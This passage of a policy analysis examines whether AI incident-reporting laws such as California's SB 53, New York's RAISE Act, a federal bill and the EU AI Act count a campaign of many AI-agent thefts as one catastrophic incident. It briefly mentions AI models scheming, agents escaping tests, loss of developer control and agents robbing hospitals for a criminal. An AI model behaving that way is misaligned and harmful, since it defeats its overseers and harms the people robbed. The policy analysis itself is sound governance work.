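The federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. An order could cover the whole model or only particular users and uses. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, then a renewable 90-day final order. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

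The Secretary could act before losses reached $1 billion. Ten weeks into the slow hospital campaign, losses would total $300 million, and the Secretary could argue that the same agents might rob the remaining 300 hospitals at any moment, for another $900 million. That $900 million is just short of the threshold, so the argument would need more potential victims or larger losses. Even then, the developer could reply that a possible attack is not necessarily impending, and that the criminal has shown no sign of speeding up.

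A narrow reading of "single incident" would not always help developers. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If a slow campaign does not count as a catastrophic risk, that limit would not apply, and the government could use any other power it has without the bill's deadlines and hearings.

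The bill could make the gap in reporting harder for states to fill. It would bar them from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". This phrase has no casualty or damage threshold, so it probably covers slow campaigns that the bill itself would not require developers to report. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

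### Testing a different set of reporting rules

Gomez and colleagues used their eight criteria for international escalation to test how well reporting rules detect real incidents, including ones that build up gradually. For each of their ten cases, they asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time, then changed some of the facts to see whether the result would change. Five cases warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response.

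The paper correctly notes that SB 53's phrase "a single incident" comes with "no aggregation provision", but this doesn't establish that the law counts every attack separately. A law without a rule for adding incidents together can still use "incident" to mean an event with many victims.

The two cases that the researchers call cumulative also differ from a campaign of break-ins, because their harm is diffuse. In one, thousands of unconnected people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. In the other, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. SB 53 would not cover either case, even under a generous rule for adding harms together, because the models' conduct is not on the statute's list.

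The case most like the 400 break-ins was the state-sponsored espionage that used Claude. It needed no aggregation because it met a separate criterion for immediate escalation, which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of developer control. Espionage does not clearly fit any of these, so the escalation may depend on a broad reading of loss of control. A set of Russian influence operations qualified for escalation partly because the researchers grouped related events, but spreading false news is not listed conduct either. The study therefore gives good reasons to look for patterns, but it does not test whether its criteria would catch a campaign of small thefts.

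The paper's references to SB 53 also need correcting. It cites section 1107 for the reporting rules, but in the codified text on Counsel Stack, that section begins a Labor Code chapter on reports by employees. The incident-reporting duty is in the Business and Professions Code. The paper also states that stolen weights can trigger a report through property damage, but the reporting rule requires death or bodily injury. The property-damage criterion may come from a separate definition in the whistleblower chapter. Because of this difference, 400 thefts committed with stolen weights would be reportable under the paper's version but not under the actual rule.

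### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act uses lower and less exact thresholds. It defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and "serious harm to property" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Reporting deadlines are 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other harm.

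The Act sets no figure for property damage, so a $3 million theft might be serious enough by itself, and adding up 400 of them would then matter less. The word "malfunctioning" could also help bring a campaign under the Act. If a safeguard failed for 40 weeks and let agents rob hospitals during that time, a lawyer could call the failure one malfunction that led to every theft. A developer would answer that a model that follows a criminal's orders is not malfunctioning.

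Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a duty to track and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to. The Code also asks them to assess risks in advance, including the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks. Neither requirement depends on a single incident causing a billion dollars of damage.

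European law does not fully solve the counting problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU, California and New York all leave the general term "incident" undefined. They say it remains unsettled when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader definition that includes a "series of events", but that definition does not bind American courts.

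### Who could settle the meaning?

A court could decide whether the 400 thefts were one incident if an attorney general sued the developer for failing to report them. The developer would have committed one violation if they were, and none under that rule if each theft was a separate incident. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California's is $1 million per violation. Because these penalties are small, an attorney general might prefer a broader claim under another law, as Bonta did. The New York law also gives victims no right to sue under it, so the robbed organizations could not enforce the reporting duty themselves.

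An attorney general could also publish an interpretation without suing anyone. California courts give weight to the attorney general's formal opinions but need not follow them. A settlement with one developer could include a rule for counting attacks, but the rule would bind only that developer.

California's Office of Emergency Services has less formal power, but it designs the reporting form and decides which reports to examine closely. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make. From 2027, the office must publish annual reports with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. These annual reports could show whether developers are describing campaigns as one incident, many incidents or none.

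New York's office within the Department of Financial Services has the clearest route to requiring reports of distributed campaigns. Besides its power to implement the law, it may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require reports of coordinated campaigns without deciding whether they are single incidents. A developer might argue that the power only covers more information about events that are already reportable, since one of the law's examples is information after a critical safety incident. The office could reasonably answer that the list of examples is expressly incomplete. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law.

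Legislatures could settle the matter completely. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

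A new definition may take time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposal for federal oversight, compares the term "critical safety incident" with those in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The institute wrote that four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

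The changes that followed the Hugging Face breach may also not cover distributed campaigns. A rule requiring developers to report every loss of control, such as an agent escaping from a test, would not cover 400 thefts by agents that follow a criminal's instructions.

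## Why limit the definition to one incident, and do the reasons hold?

The best reason for the single-incident requirement is that, if the law counted only total harm, ordinary crime could make any popular model "catastrophic". That reason holds, but it only justifies requiring some link between the harms, and a common plan or operator would be enough. Three weaker arguments concern how easily investigators can trace harm to a model, whether a developer can see the harm, and whether these laws should cover only rare disasters. No sponsor or legislative analyst appears to have published a reason for the requirement, so much of the case for it is a reconstruction.

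### What companies and critics have said

The closest thing on record to a reason for limiting the definition to one incident comes from critics of SB 53. In July 2025, when the bill still covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected to that wording in a letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They called the definition contradictory and complained that it was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill".

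The groups were right that the extra words made the definition broader, but it was not contradictory, since it listed three alternatives. The committee had their letter when it proposed its own amendments that month, which lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept the words the groups disliked. By September the words were gone. In the extracts from a new letter published in the committee's September analysis, the groups welcomed recent improvements and no longer complained about this part of the definition. A concession to the groups is therefore the most likely explanation for the change, although nobody involved appears to have confirmed it.

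Other comments were less specific. BSA, a software industry group, called the bill's concept of catastrophic risk "unworkable". Anthropic supported the bill and described catastrophic risks as ones that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", but did not discuss how to count incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted a stronger law, criticized SB 53 for lacking verification, minimum standards and emergency powers, but did not mention the single-incident requirement.

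### Would ordinary crime make every popular model catastrophic?

Industry groups have come close to making this argument. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, complained in a coalition letter against SB 1047 that the bill's definition of critical harm included "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. The complaint was somewhat overstated, because a phishing campaign that killed nobody would have had to cause at least $500 million in damage to meet that definition.

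A better version of the argument, which is a reconstruction, concerns unrelated crimes. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and in one year 2 million of them each have it commit one $600 fraud by itself. The total is $1.2 billion, the same as from 400 coordinated thefts of $3 million each.

| Rule | Largest total from 2 million unrelated frauds | Largest total from 400 coordinated thefts |
|---|---|---|
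| Add up all harm involving the model | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Treat each attack as its own incident | $600 | $3 million |
| Add up attacks under one plan or operator | $600 | $1.2 billion |

Adding up all the harm counts the unrelated frauds as a catastrophe. Treating each attack as its own incident excludes both the frauds and the coordinated thefts. Only a rule that groups attacks by a common plan or operator separates the two cases.

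A bare total also measures popularity as much as danger. If U is the number of users, q the share who commit a fraud and L the average loss, the total passes the threshold when:

U × q × L > $1 billion

If a model has 500 million users and each fraud causes $600 in losses, total losses pass the $1 billion threshold once more than one user in 300 commits a fraud. With a billion users, one in 600 would be enough, even though each user would be half as likely to commit fraud. The total would also keep growing, because the definition has no time limit. A model involved in $50 million of fraud a year would pass the threshold in just over 20 years.

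The list of covered conduct would exclude many of these frauds, since a person who has a model write emails and does the rest himself is supervising it. The list will exclude a smaller share as agents carry out more frauds from start to finish, so the laws do need some rule to keep unrelated crimes apart.

A common-plan rule would have its own hard cases. Suppose a programmer sells a fraud agent to 10,000 customers, and each uses it to take $600 from each of 200 people. The thefts again total $1.2 billion. If the programmer picks the victims and takes a share of every theft, the customers look like members of one operation. If he charges a flat fee and has no further contact with the customers, he is more like a shop that sells crowbars. Courts would have to decide where one operation ends, but they already face similar questions when prosecutors charge a supplier with conspiracy.

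The Chamber of Commerce and its allies would probably still object, because they opposed the July text even though it already required a scheme or course of conduct. They argued that criminals could already do such damage with ransomware, and that the law should concentrate on dangers unique to advanced AI. That goal is fair, but the number of incidents is a poor test of whether a danger is new. NotPetya was one incident and needed no AI. A campaign in which unsupervised agents rob 400 companies is arguably the newer danger, since few human gangs could work on so many targets at once. The committee wrote that models could commit crimes in new ways because they could operate with "minimal or no human prompting".

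### Is one event easier to trace to a model?

A plausible reason for the limit, though nobody appears to have given it, is that the model's role may be easier to establish for a single incident. The model must have contributed materially to the harm, and someone has to establish that for every loss in the total. That may take 400 investigations for 400 thefts, but only one for a single attack.

The number of accounts and the quality of the records probably matter more than the number of attacks. An attacker might do $1.2 billion of damage to a payment network in one night, using 200 accounts opened under false names at three AI companies. Investigators would have to connect the accounts to him, work out which model did which part of the work, and decide whether each contribution was material. If another criminal used a single account to rob 400 companies over six weeks, one set of logs might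 list every victim.

A campaign also leaves investigators some room for error. At $3 million each, 334 thefts are enough to pass the threshold, so investigators could fail to trace 66 of the 400. Tracing nine thefts in ten would prove $1.08 billion of losses, but tracing only eight in ten would prove $960 million, and the case would fail. Patchy records can therefore make a campaign harder to prove than one large attack. The state should lose a case it cannot prove, but that difficulty does not justify a definition that excludes campaigns it can prove.

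CCIA raised a related worry about SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, asking whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead with a model if it could not rule out harm from "future intervening acts of a third party". That is a serious question about liability, but it applies equally to one attack and to 400, because a criminal's decision comes between the model and the harm in both cases. SB 53 also has no duty of reasonable care.

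### Can a developer see losses spread over many victims?

A developer can often see what its model did but not what the victims lost. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar complaint about systems that other companies build on a developer's model, saying it would be "infeasible" for the developer to report incidents in systems it did not control. They did not offer this as a reason to exclude campaigns, and the complaint applies equally to one large attack.

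A single event can have as many victims as a campaign. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. Most people would call the outage one incident, yet CrowdStrike could not have determined the size of those losses from its own records.

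Banking law has a partial solution. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under Treasury regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. An AI law could similarly require a developer to count several attacks as one only when it knows they have a common operator. The law could also set a threshold for something the developer can see, such as the number of organizations attacked.

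State officials could then add up the losses. California's expert working group recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The group said, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted, that "aggregating information about incidents from developers and users" would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, so the developer does not need a final loss figure when it first reports.

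This approach would reduce customers' privacy, because a developer has to compare their activity closely to discover that 200 accounts belong to one operator. CCIA objected on privacy grounds to SB 1047's duties on cloud providers, and customers might object to this approach too. The additional loss of privacy may be modest, however, because developers already look for linked accounts when they investigate misuse.

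### Should these laws cover only rare disasters?

The Assembly committee's remark about "the most dire situations" supports a high threshold more than a one-incident limit, because the bill still covered schemes at the time.

Google DeepMind researchers put the general idea more directly in a 2025 paper quoted in the external review, writing that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Their example was a self-driving car crash, which would not count as severe because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly. They set no exact threshold for severe harm and left that decision to society.

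The principle does not settle whether a campaign counts as one event or many. One car crash is ordinary, but if someone tampered with 500 cars so that one crashed every day, few people would call the whole series ordinary. Likewise, companies regularly lose $3 million to thieves, but one criminal rarely steals that much from each of 400 companies. The harm "happens regularly" if each theft is counted separately, but not if the campaign is counted as a whole, so the definition still needs a rule for grouping incidents.

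A related argument, that ordinary crime should be left to other laws, is partly right. Prosecutors can charge the thief under the federal hacking statute, which lets them add up losses across victims. But that statute does not require the developer to plan for such thefts or report them. California's legislators also declined to leave these crimes entirely to other laws. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had suggested narrowing the focus to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the final text still lists extortion, theft by false pretense and cyberattacks.

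If each theft counted as a separate incident, the theft part of the definition would rarely apply, though it could still cover a very large one. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, in an operation the FBI attributed to North Korea.

The trade groups' better argument was that a focused safety plan is more effective. A company that has to prepare for every kind of misuse may prepare badly for the worst kinds. This is a good reason to exclude diffuse harm and unrelated frauds, but a weaker reason to exclude campaigns, because agents need mostly the same skills to rob 400 companies in six weeks as in one night, and developers already have to assess those skills.

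### Scoring harm by event in official risk assessment

Official guidance on risk often scores harm one event at a time. The drafters of SB 53 may have followed that practice, although the committee's analyses do not mention it.

ProtectUK's *Stage 1* (2024), British counter-terrorism guidance for organizations, uses "an event-based approach", in which an organization writes scenarios that each describe how a security failure could occur and what might follow. Under ProtectUK's method for measuring impact, the organization then rates each risk on a four-level scale in up to seven areas and takes the highest rating as the overall score. It does not add the ratings together, just as the AI laws have no formula for combining deaths with property loss.

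The external review of Google DeepMind's work uses a standard closer to that of the AI laws. Six reviewers examined the company's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not define severe harm in its argument, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, "arising from a single incident".

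The reviewers based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and on a severity scale they attributed to the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). By their account, harm is "severe" on that scale if one incident causes billions of pounds of economic damage, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

NPSA's own guide, *Protective Security Risk Management*, contains no such figures. In it, NPSA advises organizations to assess the likelihood and impact of a "threat event" and lets them choose how to calculate the risk. The guide supports scoring harm by event, but the figures come from the reviewers' account. The review is also weak evidence for the wording of the AI laws, because one of its two sources is New York's copy of California's definition.

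An assessor who scores risks by event can still define an event broadly. For example, "one group robs 400 hospitals over 40 weeks" could be a single scenario, scored on its total harm. The British methods also account for likelihood, as a calculation of expected harm does, so a frequent, moderate loss can rank above a rare, large one, which the AI laws' fixed threshold does not allow.

The British guidance is also written for organizations that want to protect themselves, and a hospital that criminals rob once has only one event to score. But an AI developer's model may be involved in the robberies of all 400 hospitals, so a method that works well for each victim can miss most of what the developer needs to consider.

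### Would anyone split harm to stay below the threshold?

Thresholds can tempt people to stay just under them. Some bank customers know that large cash deposits are reported, so they split theirs into amounts below the $10,000 threshold to avoid being reported. Congress made this a crime in 1986.

A criminal who uses AI agents has much less reason to split his attacks to stay under the threshold. The state AI laws place no duties on him, and other laws already punish his thefts whether they total $900 million or $1.2 billion. The federal bill might give him a slight reason, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model he relies on, but he could often switch to another.

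Criminals have better reasons to keep each theft small than avoiding these laws. A company may quietly pay $500,000 but call the police over a demand for $50 million, and ten attacks a week attract less attention than 400 in one night. Criminals may therefore choose slow campaigns, which probably fall outside the definition, even if they have never heard of these laws.

A developer cannot split up a criminal's attacks, but it can choose whether to describe them as one incident or several. If it treats each theft as a separate incident, it has nothing to report under the rule on catastrophic harm. It also has a reason not to check whether several accounts belong to one operator. A common-plan rule could strengthen that incentive, because finding a link between accounts could then create a duty to report. The banking rule has the same weakness, since it depends on what the bank knows. Legislators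 could reduce the problem by also covering links that a developer would have found with reasonable care.

California's penalties are small for a large developer, so fear of bad publicity may be a stronger motive to undercount. There is no public evidence that a developer has split a campaign in its reports to stay below the threshold.

The single-incident requirement could also affect the limits developers place on customers. Suppose police need 30 days to find and stop a criminal whose agents take $3 million from each victim. If the developer's limits allow 20 thefts a day, he can take $1.8 billion before the police stop him, compared with $450 million if the limits allow five. Either limit keeps a one-day attack far below $1 billion, so a developer that considered only one-day attacks would have no reason under the definition to choose the stricter limit.
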